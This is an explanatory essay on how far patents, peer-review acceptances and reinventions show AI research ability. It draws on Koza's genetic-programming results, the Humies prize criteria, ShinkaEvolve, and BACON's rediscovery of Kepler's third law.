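# Patents, peer review and reinvention as measures of AI research ability

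## What are patents, peer review and reinvention supposed to measure?

AI systems now do a good deal of scientific and technical research, and people disagree about how good they are at it. People often support claims about this ability by citing a verdict that someone outside AI gave under rules written for human work, such as a patent office granting a patent on a machine's design or a conference's reviewers accepting a machine's paper. Other claims rest on reinvention, where a machine arrives at something that a person patented or published long before. Developers have made both kinds of argument since the 1990s. Whether any of this is good evidence of research ability depends on what a patent, an acceptance or a reinvention measures, which is not obvious.

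In 2005, the US patent office granted *Apparatus for improved general-purpose PID and non-PID controllers*, a patent by Keane, Koza and Streeter that describes several new controllers. A controller steers a system toward a target, the way cruise control adjusts an engine's fuel until the car reaches the speed the driver set. The standard design adds up three terms (the present error, the error accumulated over time, and the error's rate of change), and an engineer has to pick a weight for each. The patent gives new formulas for those weights, plus three controllers with a different layout. According to Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, the designs came from a method that starts with random candidate programs, scores them, and breeds the better ones by mutation and recombination.

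The same method produced the reinvented circuit, a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best initial random circuit contained a single capacitor. The final one was a ladder of seven rungs, each with a capacitor and an inductor, and Koza notes that it infringes George Campbell's patent of 1917. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that produces whole machine-learning papers. One of them scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop.

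People use patents, peer review and reinvention to infer a machine's ability from a verdict on its product. A patent may suggest that the machine can invent, a peer-reviewed paper that it can do a scientist's job, and a reinvented circuit that it would have invented the filter before Campbell if it had existed in 1916. Such inferences are usually safe with people, because we know a lot about how people work. An engineer with a patent normally picked the problem, tried things, noticed what worked, and could do something similar next year. We can't assume any of this about a machine. Its makers may have supplied the problem and the list of parts, and chosen which of a hundred outputs to submit.

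### Models, agents and scaffolds

Most current claims concern language models, which work quite differently from Koza's method. A language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, one token (roughly three quarters of a word) at a time. By itself it only produces text. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) define an agent as a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can search the literature, run code, read the output and decide on the next step. The software around the model that supplies the files, the tools and the loop is called the scaffold, or harness.

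Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, count the harness and the model together as the agent. That seems the right unit to measure here too, because a reviewer who approves a machine's paper has judged the work of the whole system, including whatever people did to set it up. The same model in a different harness might have done better or worse.

### The parts of research

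Research capability means the ability to choose a question, find an answer that nobody knew, and show that the answer is right. This also requires forming a hypothesis, doing the engineering needed to test it, judging what the evidence supports, recognising when the problem is solved or an approach won't work, and writing up the result. A trained scientist usually develops these skills together, but a machine can have some of them without the others.

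Choosing the question is the hardest part to test, because there is no agreed list of good questions to compare with. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, point out that in open-ended research, people have to choose a direction before any checkable objective exists. They show a model a research goal, the results so far and two possible next steps, one of them recommended by the human authors, but they don't call the authors' choice the correct one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a whole community as its reference. Agents worked from the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with the papers that people in those areas published in 2026. The agents fell well short. They had less trouble finding the directions people were working on than turning them into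 the concrete approaches people went on to pursue. However, fields follow fashions, so a proposal that nobody took up may have been better than the ones people pursued.

Even with the question fixed, someone must decide which experiments are worth the computing time. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers, and a separate program attempted every one, including those the models had ranked last. Model auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. But the evidence did not show that an agent's top choice was better than the first experiment it wrote down. *TasteVal* (2026) separates skill at choosing experiments from programming by giving its human experts a fixed AI coder to carry out their designs, so fast programmers get no advantage.

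An agent can succeed almost completely at one part of research while failing badly at another, and a bare "accept" or "reject" doesn't show which part succeeded. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the research questions of two unpublished papers. Researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their starting hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. But they dropped those hypotheses after tests too small to be conclusive, and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. The researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The sample is small, and stronger models have appeared since.

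### Why outside verdicts appeal

An institutional judgment is a decision on novelty or merit by a body that exists to judge human work, such as a patent office, a journal or a conference. Koza's reason for wanting such judgments appears in the 2003 web page *Definition of “Human-Competitive”*, which criticizes AI researchers for often demonstrating their methods on "contrived toy problems" that interested nobody outside their own group. The page proposes eight criteria, any one of which makes a machine's result "human-competitive". A past patent on the same invention is enough, and so is a result at least as good as one that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new. These criteria are attractive because the judgments come from outside AI. A patent examiner has no stake in what AI researchers find interesting, and the makers of a system cannot quietly substitute an easier test.

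Such bodies can also judge work that has no answer key. The standard way to test a language model is a benchmark dataset, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a curated selection of questions and answers. That works for school arithmetic but not for a question that nobody has answered yet, whereas a reviewer can assess a paper with a surprising conclusion. Yamada and colleagues accordingly call blind peer review, in which the reviewers do not know who or what wrote a paper, "perhaps the ultimate and fairest test" of their system. Peer review also provides a ready-made comparison group, because thousands of people have been through the same process.

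Patent examiners and peer reviewers make their decisions independently of an AI system's developers, but they only judge the work they receive. The developers still choose what to submit, where to submit it and what to announce afterwards.

### Validity and reliability

Psychologists met this problem when they tried to test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and broke each into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for the phenomenon, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer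 key.

The same scheme can describe a patent. The phenomenon would be inventive ability, the task is to produce an application that an examiner will allow, and the metric is whether the patent is granted or refused. Patent offices have had no reason to check how well the task and metric stand in for inventive ability, because their job is to decide who gets a legal right.

Purpose-built benchmarks are often weak on this point too. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and nearly half of those that defined their phenomenon used a contested definition. When an ability has several components, Bean and colleagues advise measuring each one separately, which is impossible with a single patent grant or paper acceptance. They also describe content validity, which is whether a task covers everything important in the phenomenon. For instance,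 if people chose the question for a machine, the acceptance of its paper is not evidence that the machine can choose questions.

A reliable test gives the same work the same result a second time, but it isn't necessarily valid. Head circumference, for example, can be measured very reliably but is nearly useless as a test of intelligence. Low reliability does limit validity, by an amount one can calculate. Kirgis and colleagues recount experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which about half of the variation in review scores turned out to be subjective. If that half is unrelated to a paper's quality, the correlation between one reviewer's score and the paper's quality can be at most the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, and it reaches that only if the other half reflects quality alone. Averaging over several reviewers raises this limit but doesn't correct for a blind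 spot they all share.

### Reproduction, rediscovery and discovery

How much of the answer the system has at the start also matters. Reproduction means repeating a study whose method and result the system already has. In CORE-Bench, one of the tests that Kirgis and colleagues list, agents get the code and data of a published computational study and have to reproduce it, which tests little besides engineering.

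Rediscovery means reaching a known result without being told it, as with Campbell's filter. Fei and colleagues built 100 such tasks from published papers. They tell the agent what the field knew and what anomaly remained, but withhold the paper's method, claims and conclusion. The agent has to plan, search the literature, run the computations, analyse the results, write a report and review it. This is a much harder test than reproduction, but the choice of question still helps the agent. Whoever set the task knew that the question had an answer and that the answer was worth publishing, whereas a working scientist usually knows neither.

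Discovery means finding an answer that nobody had. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand of its agents had produced, in 88 hours, a proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. Checking the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step, took a further 17 hours, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. The agents' work therefore bears on two of the three abilities in the definition above: finding a new answer and showing that it is right. The agents did not choose the question, which the Clay Mathematics Institute had put on a list of seven prize problems in 2000.

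### Five questions

How much a particular patent, acceptance or reinvention is worth as evidence comes down to five questions.

1. Does the judgment track quality? NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments, but does not expect them to verify every line, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. A pass therefore means that the work looked sound to a busy expert, which is evidence of quality but some way short of proof.

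2. Would the judgment be the same if someone repeated it? When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A single acceptance near the threshold may owe a lot to luck.

3. How many attempts lie behind the success? If each of a system's papers has a one-in-five chance of passing and its makers submit ten, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer can announce that one and stay silent about the rest. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, took the opposite course, freezing the system after a pilot run and then reporting all five runs, pilot included.

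4. What did people supply? Before a run of genetic programming, according to Koza (2004), in *Introduction to Genetic Programming*, people settle the inputs that programs may use, the functions that may combine them, the measure that scores each candidate, the parameters of the run, and the rule for stopping and picking a result. With agents the human share can shrink to a sentence and still matter a great deal. Fujimura at one stage removed a restriction to computer science and added a hint about societal problems. Of the agent's next 15 candidate questions, 14 concerned societal problems, against none in the two runs before. (Other instructions changed at the same time, so the hint may not deserve all of the credit.)

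5. Could the answer have leaked? Contamination is the presence of a test's answer, or strong hints to it, in what the system trained on, can look up or hears from people. Even a discovery can raise the issue. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes run after word of his own progress had reached the company, while OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had typed into its coding tool. For reinventions the issue is unavoidable. A program that starts from random circuits has read no patents, so hints of Campbell's filter could have got in only through the choices of the people who set up the run. A language model has very likely read textbook accounts of ladder filters, and the same feat from it would be worth much less.

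## What does the record of human-competitive results show?

Genetic programming, the breeding method behind Koza's controllers and his ladder filter, has the longest record of machine results measured against human work. Koza kept lists of its successes, and an annual prize, the Humies, has rewarded new ones since 2004. The record contains some real inventions, but many of the results sound more impressive than they are, partly because the standard was lenient and partly because people did work that the standard doesn't count.

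### The eight criteria

The eight criteria, which Koza labels A to H, depend on five quite different kinds of judge.

- **Patent offices.** (A) Someone patented the invention in the past, or the result improves on a patented invention, or it would qualify today as a patentable new one.
- **Scientific journals.** (B) The result is at least as good as one that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new at the time. (D) A journal could publish the result as new science, whether or not a machine made it.
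- **Expert archives.** (C) The result is at least as good as one in a database that an internationally recognised panel of scientists maintains.
- **The opinion of a field.** (E) The result at least equals the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have kept improving. (F) It at least equals something that the field considered an achievement when it first appeared. (G) It solves a problem of "indisputable difficulty".
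- **Contest organisers.** (H) The result wins a regulated competition against people or human-written programs, or holds its own in one.

These standards differ greatly. In 1996 genetic programming found a rule for a standard puzzle about cellular automata (grids of simple cells that update in step) that beat every rule people had written for it. This result gets one line in Koza's list, as does a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup contest. The soccer program presumably qualified as holding its own.

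Half of the criteria (A, B, C and F) also let a result qualify by equalling an older one. A machine that in 1999 matched a result from 1925 could count as human-competitive by the standard of 1925. Criterion G has a different weakness, because it doesn't specify who decides that a problem's difficulty is beyond dispute.

### How a run bred the ladder filter

In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues describe how genetic programming arrived at Campbell's ladder. They wanted a filter that passes signals below 1,000 Hz and blocks those above 2,000 Hz.

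The researchers began with a stub of a circuit, which they call the embryo. It had an input, an output, two fixed resistors and two plain wires, and it did nothing interesting until the program changed those wires.

Each candidate that the method breeds is a small program, a branching set of instructions for growing a circuit out of the embryo. An instruction can turn a wire into a capacitor or an inductor, copy a component in series or in parallel, connect a point to ground, join two distant points, remove a component, or stop work on that part of the circuit. Sums and differences of random constants set the value of each component, across a range of ten orders of magnitude. For this problem the team allowed only capacitors and inductors.

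To score a candidate, the system runs its instructions and passes the finished circuit to SPICE, a standard circuit simulator of 217,000 lines of code. SPICE works out the output voltage at 101 frequencies between 1 Hz and 100,000 Hz. An ideal filter would put out exactly 1 volt at the 61 frequencies up to 1,000 Hz and exactly 0 volts at the 35 frequencies from 2,000 Hz upwards. The five frequencies in between don't count. The score is

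F = Σ wᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the gap between the actual and the ideal voltage at frequency i. The weight wᵢ is 1 if the voltage is acceptable (at least 0.97 volts where the filter should pass the signal, at most 0.001 volts where it should block it) and 10 if it is not. Lower scores are better. A circuit that SPICE cannot simulate at all gets a penalty of 100 million.

The first generation consisted of 640,000 random programs, most of which built circuits that SPICE could not simulate. Programs with better scores were more likely to become parents. Recombination replaced a branch of one parent with a branch of the same type from another, so a useful piece of circuit could end up in a new setting. Mutation changed a piece at random. The population was split across 64 processors, with 10,000 programs on each. In every generation, each processor sent copies of some of its better programs to its four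 neighbours, which let good pieces spread without making the whole population alike too quickly.

Generation 32 of one run produced the seven-rung ladder, a circuit with a score of 0.00781 and an acceptable voltage at every frequency that counted. By then the run had gone through about 21 million candidates (640,000 programs in each of 33 generations, including the initial random one).

People, rather than the system, recognised the layout as a ladder and knew that Campbell had patented it. Other runs on the same problem produced other layouts that engineers know, including the elliptic filter that Wilhelm Cauer patented in the 1930s.

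### The tallies

By the end of 2003, Koza's group counted 36 human-competitive results from genetic programming. Of these, 21 matched earlier patents, 11 by infringing them and 10 by doing the same job in a different way. Two more were new inventions, both covered by a single controller patent, number 6,847,851, which the group applied for in July 2002 and received in 2005.

In 2010 Koza listed 76 results from many research groups. The number related to patents had grown to 31, of which 29 matched earlier patents and two were the same new inventions as before. Koza wrote that most of the patent matches were novel solutions that did not infringe. This seems to contradict the 2003 count, in which a slight majority of the designs infringed.

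The two statements are consistent, given the cases Koza had in mind. His evidence in 2010 was six electronic circuits that other people had patented in 2000 and 2001, and six lens systems with patents from 1940 to 2000. In each set, only one evolved design infringed. The 2003 count already included the six circuits but not the lenses, which came later, so subtracting the circuits gives the figures for the other cases in that count.

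| Patent matches | Infringing | Same job, different design |
|---|---|---|
| 15 older inventions, counted by 2003 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 lens systems, added in 2005 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 15 |

Two other matches, a mechanical linkage from 1841 and a vibration absorber from 1911, bring the total to 29. Koza does not say whether those designs infringe. So "most" is true by a wide margin in the two sets he examined, but only narrowly overall.

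Koza explains the low rate of infringement by saying that a patent describes one solution to a problem that usually has others, and nothing in the search favors the one a person happened to think of. That seems right, but two thirds of the matches to older inventions did infringe, probably because of how those matches came about. For the circuits of 2000 and 2001, the group took its specification from a particular patent and checked the evolved design against that patent. With the filters, the group could compare whatever evolved with the whole literature on filters, which made a match much easier to find. The low-pass problem alone led to both Campbell's patent and Cauer's, which are separate entries on the list. There are also fewer sensible ways to build a filter from two kinds of part than to build a modern circuit from transistors.

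"Infringes" here means that Koza's group judged the design to fall within the wording of Campbell's patent. Nobody could have sued over it, because the patent expired decades before anyone evolved a ladder filter.

The non-infringing designs are more interesting as engineering because the machine found its own way to do the job, but the patent office's judgment gives them less support. The examiner judged the original design to be new and never saw the machine's circuit. To count such a circuit under criterion A, someone has to argue that it improves on the patented one or could be patented itself. In 15 of the 27 cases in the table, then, the old patent shows that the problem was once worth solving, but not whether the machine's solution was inventive.

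### What people put in

One objection is that the people running the program did the clever part. Koza grants that one might expect a user to need "considerable insight and in-depth knowledge" to set up a search that could succeed, but replies that in many of the 76 results the researchers simply used the notation that engineers in the field already use.

For the lenses, the key building instruction added a surface of a given curvature, followed by a given material, at a given distance from the previous surface. A row of a standard lens table contains the same information. For the antennas, the instruction was to draw a straight wire of a given length at a given angle. Anyone could copy these formats from a manual without understanding optics or radio.

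Koza and colleagues likewise say that they gave the filter search no circuit theory, including the mathematics that engineers use to design filters. Their best evidence comes from changing only the scoring to ask for the opposite kind of filter, one that blocks low frequencies and passes high ones. In generation 27 of one run, the search produced another ladder, with the capacitors and inductors swapped. Engineers know that the swap works because of a symmetry in the equations for the two components, but nobody had told the program about that symmetry.

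They also evolved a circuit to steer a robot that moves at constant speed and can't turn sharply. The score measured only the time the robot took to reach its targets. For some nearby targets, the fastest route starts by driving away, and the circuit did this although the score did not specifically reward it. Its total time was within 2% of the best possible.

All of this is good evidence that people did not plant the answers, but the filter shows how much else they supplied.

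The team allowed only capacitors and inductors for the filter, and transistors and resistors for the robot circuit. Choosing the right parts for each job takes at least a little knowledge of electronics, and it removes a huge number of useless circuits from the search. The team also drew on engineering knowledge for the filter's specification, setting the limits on output voltage to match what a known design, a fifth-order elliptic filter, can achieve. They therefore knew before the run that a solution existed and roughly how complicated it had to be.

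The simulator matters most, because SPICE contains the circuit theory that the building instructions lack. It applied the laws of electricity to each of the search's 21 million attempts and returned an exact score, so the program itself needed no knowledge of electronics. An engineer would also use a simulator, but most research questions don't come with one, and for many of them most of the work is figuring out how to tell a good answer from a bad one.

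Koza concedes that the scoring formula does not usually cover everything the original inventor had in mind, consciously or not. A filter that meets the voltage limits might be expensive to build or sensitive to small errors in its parts, and the formula above does not measure either problem.

Koza's reply therefore answers one objection but not another. The search found the design by itself, which was a real achievement and, in 1996, a surprising one. But people chose the problem, knew it was soluble, wrote the test, and recognised what the answer was worth. So these results are evidence of an ability to find answers in fields where a program can check them.

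### Failed runs and computing power

Failures are a fairly small problem here, at least at the level of single runs. Koza and colleagues got a satisfactory circuit on the first or second run for all six problems in their paper, and when they needed a second run, the first had nearly succeeded. Koza, Bennett and colleagues report the same for eight circuits in a related paper, so the ladder filter was not a rare success among hundreds of runs.

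The published record doesn't show how many problems the researchers tried and gave up on, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the list of 76 successes. Genetic programming could succeed on nine in ten new design problems or on one in a hundred, and a person would want to know which before calling it an inventor.

Koza's table of his group's 28 results up to 2002, sorted by the computer that produced them, is the nearest thing to a record of failure. The first computer, used from 1987 to 1994, produced none. A machine nine times as fast as the first produced two, one 204 times as fast produced 12, one 1,481 times as fast produced two, and one 13,900 times as fast produced 12. The results also became more difficult, moving from toy problems to twentieth-century patents and then to patents from 2000 onwards. The two patentable inventions came from 29-day runs on the fastest machine.

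Koza concludes that results improve with computing power. The counts alone don't show this very well, since they go up, down and up again, and the group was improving its methods and picking new problems at the same time. The conclusion is still plausible, because if a method works by trying millions of candidates, a faster machine will let it find things that a slower one can't, even if the method itself is no better. A patent on the result wouldn't show whether it came from a faster machine or a better method.

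### Who did the judging

Someone also has to decide whether a result meets one of the criteria. The Humies had already recognised 31 of the 76 results on the list, but Koza judged that the other 45, many of them older than the prize, qualified.

The Humies were meant to make this more public. They are open to results from any kind of evolutionary computation, the family of methods that includes genetic programming. The organisers announce the winners at GECCO, the field's main conference. Entrants must already have published the work, and they explain in writing which criteria they believe it meets and why.

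Kannappan, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners*, counted the criteria met by the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013. Only 10 met the patent criterion, while 29 were publishable as new science, 26 solved a problem of indisputable difficulty, and 20 equalled a result that a journal had once accepted. The average winner met between three and four criteria. Winners therefore usually qualified as human-competitive through publication or a field's opinion of the problem, although patents get most of the attention.

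The figure of 29 is a little odd, because all 42 winners had published their work. The other 13 presumably published theirs as contributions to evolutionary computation, without claiming that an engineer or a physicist would have found the result new if a person had produced it.

Some of the winners hold up well. Lee Spector and colleagues took the top prize in 2008 for finding formulas with special properties in small algebraic systems, a task mathematicians had worked on for decades. Their search beat every earlier method by several orders of magnitude in either time or formula length. It also led to new theory that a mathematician then published separately, which is outside confirmation that the result mattered.

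The judges, however, come from within evolutionary computation. SIGEVO, the professional group that runs GECCO, lists Wolfgang Banzhaf, Stephanie Forrest, Erik Goodman and Spector among the 2025 judges, and Koza as the competition's annual sponsor. Forrest and Spector have both won gold. Spector and Moshe Sipper, who between them had won eight Humies, were among the researchers who analysed the first decade of winners. In that analysis they treat any entry that won an award as "necessarily human-competitive", which makes the judges' decision true by definition.

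None of this is improper, since the field is small and its experts are the people best able to read the entries. Judges have to step aside when a finalist is a close associate, but that rule can't remove an interest they all share. The organisers say openly that they want to "enhance the prestige of the field", and a panel with that aim is poorly placed to announce that no entry in a given year was good enough.

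### From eight criteria to four

In 2026 the organisers replaced the eight criteria with four. The Humies page *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present* lists both sets. The table compares them and includes Kannappan and colleagues' count of how many winners met each old criterion in the first decade.

| Old criterion | Winners, 2004–2013 (of 42) | Since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A: matches or improves on a past patent, or is patentable today | 10 | A: patentable today |
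| B: equals a result that a journal once accepted as new | 20 | No equivalent |
| C: equals a result in an expert archive | 8 | No equivalent |
| D: publishable as new science | 29 | B: published as new science in a peer-reviewed journal |
| E: equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem | 25 | C: beats the latest human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem of indisputable difficulty |
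| F: equals a past achievement | 25 | No equivalent |
| G: solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | 26 | Now a condition within C |
| H: wins a competition or holds its own | 9 | D: wins a competition |

The change is larger than it looks from the numbers. A result can no longer qualify by merely equalling earlier work. The wording has changed from "publishable" to "published" and from "equal to or better" to "better", and a place in the middle of the table no longer counts.

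The ladder filter would fail all four of the new criteria. Nobody could patent it today, no journal would publish it as new, it doesn't beat Campbell's design, and it won no contest. The other 11 infringing designs in Koza's tally would also fail to qualify on patent grounds, and the 15 non-infringing ones would qualify on those grounds only if the evolved designs were new enough to patent. The 2005 controllers would still qualify, because the patent office granted a patent on them.

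The principle behind the original list survived, and the Humies organisers describe it in their calls for entries as an "arms length" standard. Results must not be judged by the opinion of the researchers, their institution or their close associates. The organisers now also ask for enough detail to make it credible that someone else could reproduce the result, and they weigh novelty and impact when choosing the winners.

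The judging still has gaps. Criterion A covers results that "would qualify" for a patent, without requiring one, so if an entrant has no patent, the prize judges have to guess what an examiner would decide after searching for earlier inventions. Criterion C still depends on the word "indisputable", though entrants who rely on C alone must make a "clear and convincing argument" that the word fits. The format also rewards advocacy, because finalists get ten minutes and the organisers want them to spend most of it on why they deserve to win, with the description of the work "decidedly secondary".

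The prize is also limited as a measure of AI in general. If a result seems to owe most of its quality to non-evolutionary deep learning, the judges assess it on its use of evolutionary computation or its contribution to that field. A brilliant new design that a language model produced at the first attempt would therefore give them little to assess.

### ShinkaEvolve and the winners of 2026

Many recent systems sit on that boundary because they run an evolutionary loop with a language model inside it. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, for example, keeps an archive of programs, picks promising ones as parents, scores their offspring and repeats, much as Koza's system did. Koza's system made offspring by swapping and altering branches at random, whereas ShinkaEvolve uses a language model to propose edits. Far fewer of these proposals are useless, because the model was trained on a great deal of code.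 ShinkaEvolve also discards proposals that are too similar to earlier ones and learns during the run which of several language models to use.

In their entry for the 2026 prize, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, in *ShinkaEvolve*, claim the new criteria C and D.

The main evidence offered for C is the problem of fitting 26 circles into a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best result before 2025 was 2.634. AlphaEvolve, a similar system from Google DeepMind, reached 2.63586. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 after about 150 proposals, compared with 21 million candidates for the ladder filter.

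A great strength of this evidence is that anyone can check it by measuring the circles. But the improvement is tiny, at about 0.08% over the older record and 0.005% over AlphaEvolve, and criterion C sets no minimum. Beating a record means much more if many experts had tried to beat it than if a few people had set it in passing. Lange and colleagues point to decades of work on packing problems, but they don't say how many people had seriously worked on the case of 26 circles with this particular goal.

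The claim under D concerns the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, in which teams had 72 hours to write programs that map an unknown maze. The winning team, Unagi, wrote a program that translated the maze into a long list of logical constraints and gave them to a general-purpose solver. The solver's speed depends heavily on how the constraints are written, which Unagi used ShinkaEvolve to improve. After 320 trials, costing about $60, the time to solve 24-room mazes fell from 127 seconds to 13, and 30-room mazes became feasible.

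The team that used ShinkaEvolve won first place in a real contest whose organisers had no stake in the system. But the criterion requires the result itself to win, and the organisers ranked the team as a whole. The team had largely designed its program itself, and ShinkaEvolve had made one part of it about ten times faster. Nobody has rerun the contest with Unagi's original constraints to see whether the team would have won anyway. Without that test, the victory is good evidence that ShinkaEvolve is useful to strong programmers, but rather weak evidence that it can beat them.

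The rest of the entry's evidence is less independent. Lange and colleagues report that a program improved by ShinkaEvolve would have moved from fifth place to second in another contest, which the improved version did not enter. They describe a new formula for training language models that outperformed the standard one on seven benchmarks. They also mention that more than 1,150 people have starred the software on GitHub, which measures popularity.

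ShinkaEvolve reached the final but won no prize, and the Humies page gives no reasons. Using a language model can't by itself have ruled out a prize, since LLaMEA, a system of the same general kind, had won silver the year before.

In 2026, nine entries competed for four prizes. The gold went to *AutoNumerics-Zero*, in which Esteban Real and colleagues used evolution to discover better programs for computing mathematical functions. One bronze went to work on quantum search circuits that need less hardware, and the other to work on human-readable control programs that act on images.

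The silver went to a study of how sea life changed between the Eocene and the Oligocene, some 34 million years ago, based on fossils of single-celled organisms from around the world. The study, which has 16 human authors, used an evolutionary algorithm, similar to a genetic algorithm, to search through possible sequences under constraints. The algorithm may well have done this better than any person could. But people collected the fossils, asked what had happened to the oceans and decided what the answer meant, and the prize for a "human-competitive" result was awarded for their work and the algorithm's search together.

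## Does reinventing something known show an ability to invent?

*Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming* (Koza, 2008) concludes that genetic programming can serve as an "automated invention machine", even though nearly all of the method's patent matches are reinventions. Researchers have reasoned this way since the 1970s, when they began testing programs on famous scientific discoveries. They infer that a program that finds what Kepler found can do at least some of what Kepler did.

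Tests that ask a program to rediscover a known result are easy to grade, because the grader only has to compare the program's answer with the known one. Scientists have already settled whether the answer matters. Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, adds that a known target allows partial credit, since graders can count how many parts of a law the program got right and how many experiments it needed. Researchers can also give the same task to many systems, whereas only one system can be the first to solve an open problem.

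A language model that reinvents something known may have seen the answer in its training data. Programs from around 1980 were not trained on text, so they are useful for finding other reasons reinvention may not show an ability to invent.

### Kepler's third law in three steps

BACON is a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from 1978 onwards to find laws in tables of numbers. Its best-known result is Kepler's third law, which Kepler published in 1619. The law is that D³/P² is the same for every planet, where D is the planet's average distance from the sun and P is the time it takes to go round.

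BACON finds Kepler's third law with a few simple rules. If two columns of numbers rise together, it adds a column for their ratio. If one falls as the other rises, it adds a column for their product. If a column hardly varies, it reports a law. The developers gave the first version three imaginary planets, at distances 1, 4 and 9 with periods 1, 8 and 27, made up to fit the law exactly. But the rules work just as well on real planets. The distances below, in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, are those Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* gives for Tycho Brahe, whose observations Kepler used. The periods are modern values in years.

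| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.202 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.539 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so BACON tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is constant. The search takes three steps and could hardly have taken many more, because there are only 14 different formulas to try if we allow only products and ratios of D and P with powers up to three.

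Most of the difficulty lay in getting those two columns. Nobody on Earth can watch a planet complete its path around the sun. What an astronomer sees is the planet coming back to the same position relative to the sun in the sky, after an interval S. The Earth is moving too, so S differs from P. With both in years, the relation is

1/S = |1/P − 1|

Here is the same formula with S in place of P. (The Earth drops out, because we can't see it in our own sky.)

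| Planet | D | S | D³/S² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.317 | 0.58 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 1.597 | 0.15 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 2.135 | 0.78 |
| Jupiter | 5.202 | 1.092 | 118 |
| Saturn | 9.539 | 1.035 | 810 |

S increases up to Mars and then decreases, so BACON's rules about columns that rise or fall together don't apply. To calculate P from S, someone has to believe that the Earth is a planet. The P column therefore already depends on Copernicus's theory, as does the column of distances from the sun. Whoever drew up the table also left out everything else an astronomer of 1600 might have thought relevant.

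Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made this objection to BACON in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*. They thought that giving the program such a neat table was an inadvertent case of "20-20 hindsight", because Kepler had many kinds of data and could have interpreted them in many ways.

BACON's developers did not think it had an unfair start. Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, writes that their programs began from "essentially the same initial conditions" as the human discoverers. For this law Simon has a point, because Kepler was a Copernican and had both columns too. But that creates a different problem for BACON as a model of discovery. Heeffer recounts that Kepler had the necessary data for seventeen years. The idea came to him on 8 March 1618, he rejected it after a faulty calculation, and he returned to it on 15 May. If the formula is three steps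 away from the columns, finding it can't have taken seventeen years. Kepler first had to think of looking for a relation between these two quantities, at a time when he was also fitting the planets to musical intervals and nested solids.

Simon and Yulin Qin later tried the task on people. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), 14 participants received numbers equivalent to Kepler's without being told what they were. Four found the law and a fifth came close. This supports Simon's view that ordinary problem solving is enough for this step. It fits the critics' view at least as well, because the part that BACON does probably isn't what set Kepler apart if more than a quarter of the participants could do it.

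### Targets chosen with hindsight

People also choose which laws to use as tests, and they choose ones that turned out to be true. Heeffer recalls the eighteenth-century Titius–Bode law, which gives the planets' distances from the Sun, in astronomical units, as 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It works fairly well out to Uranus if the dwarf planet Ceres fills the gap at k = 8, but it fails badly for Neptune. A program that looks for patterns in tables could produce this rule as easily as Kepler's. Nobody uses it as a test of discovery, because we now know that it fails, but an astronomer in 1790 had to judge both rules without knowing that.

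Wrong formulas are easy to find. Heeffer shows that BACON's three imaginary planets also fit

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5

exactly, and calls this simpler than Kepler's law. That seems wrong, since a formula with three adjustable constants can fit almost any three points. But the example is instructive when one tries it on the real planets. It gets Jupiter and Saturn right to within about 1%, and gives Mercury a year of slightly less than zero. Three tidy data points could not have separated the two formulas.

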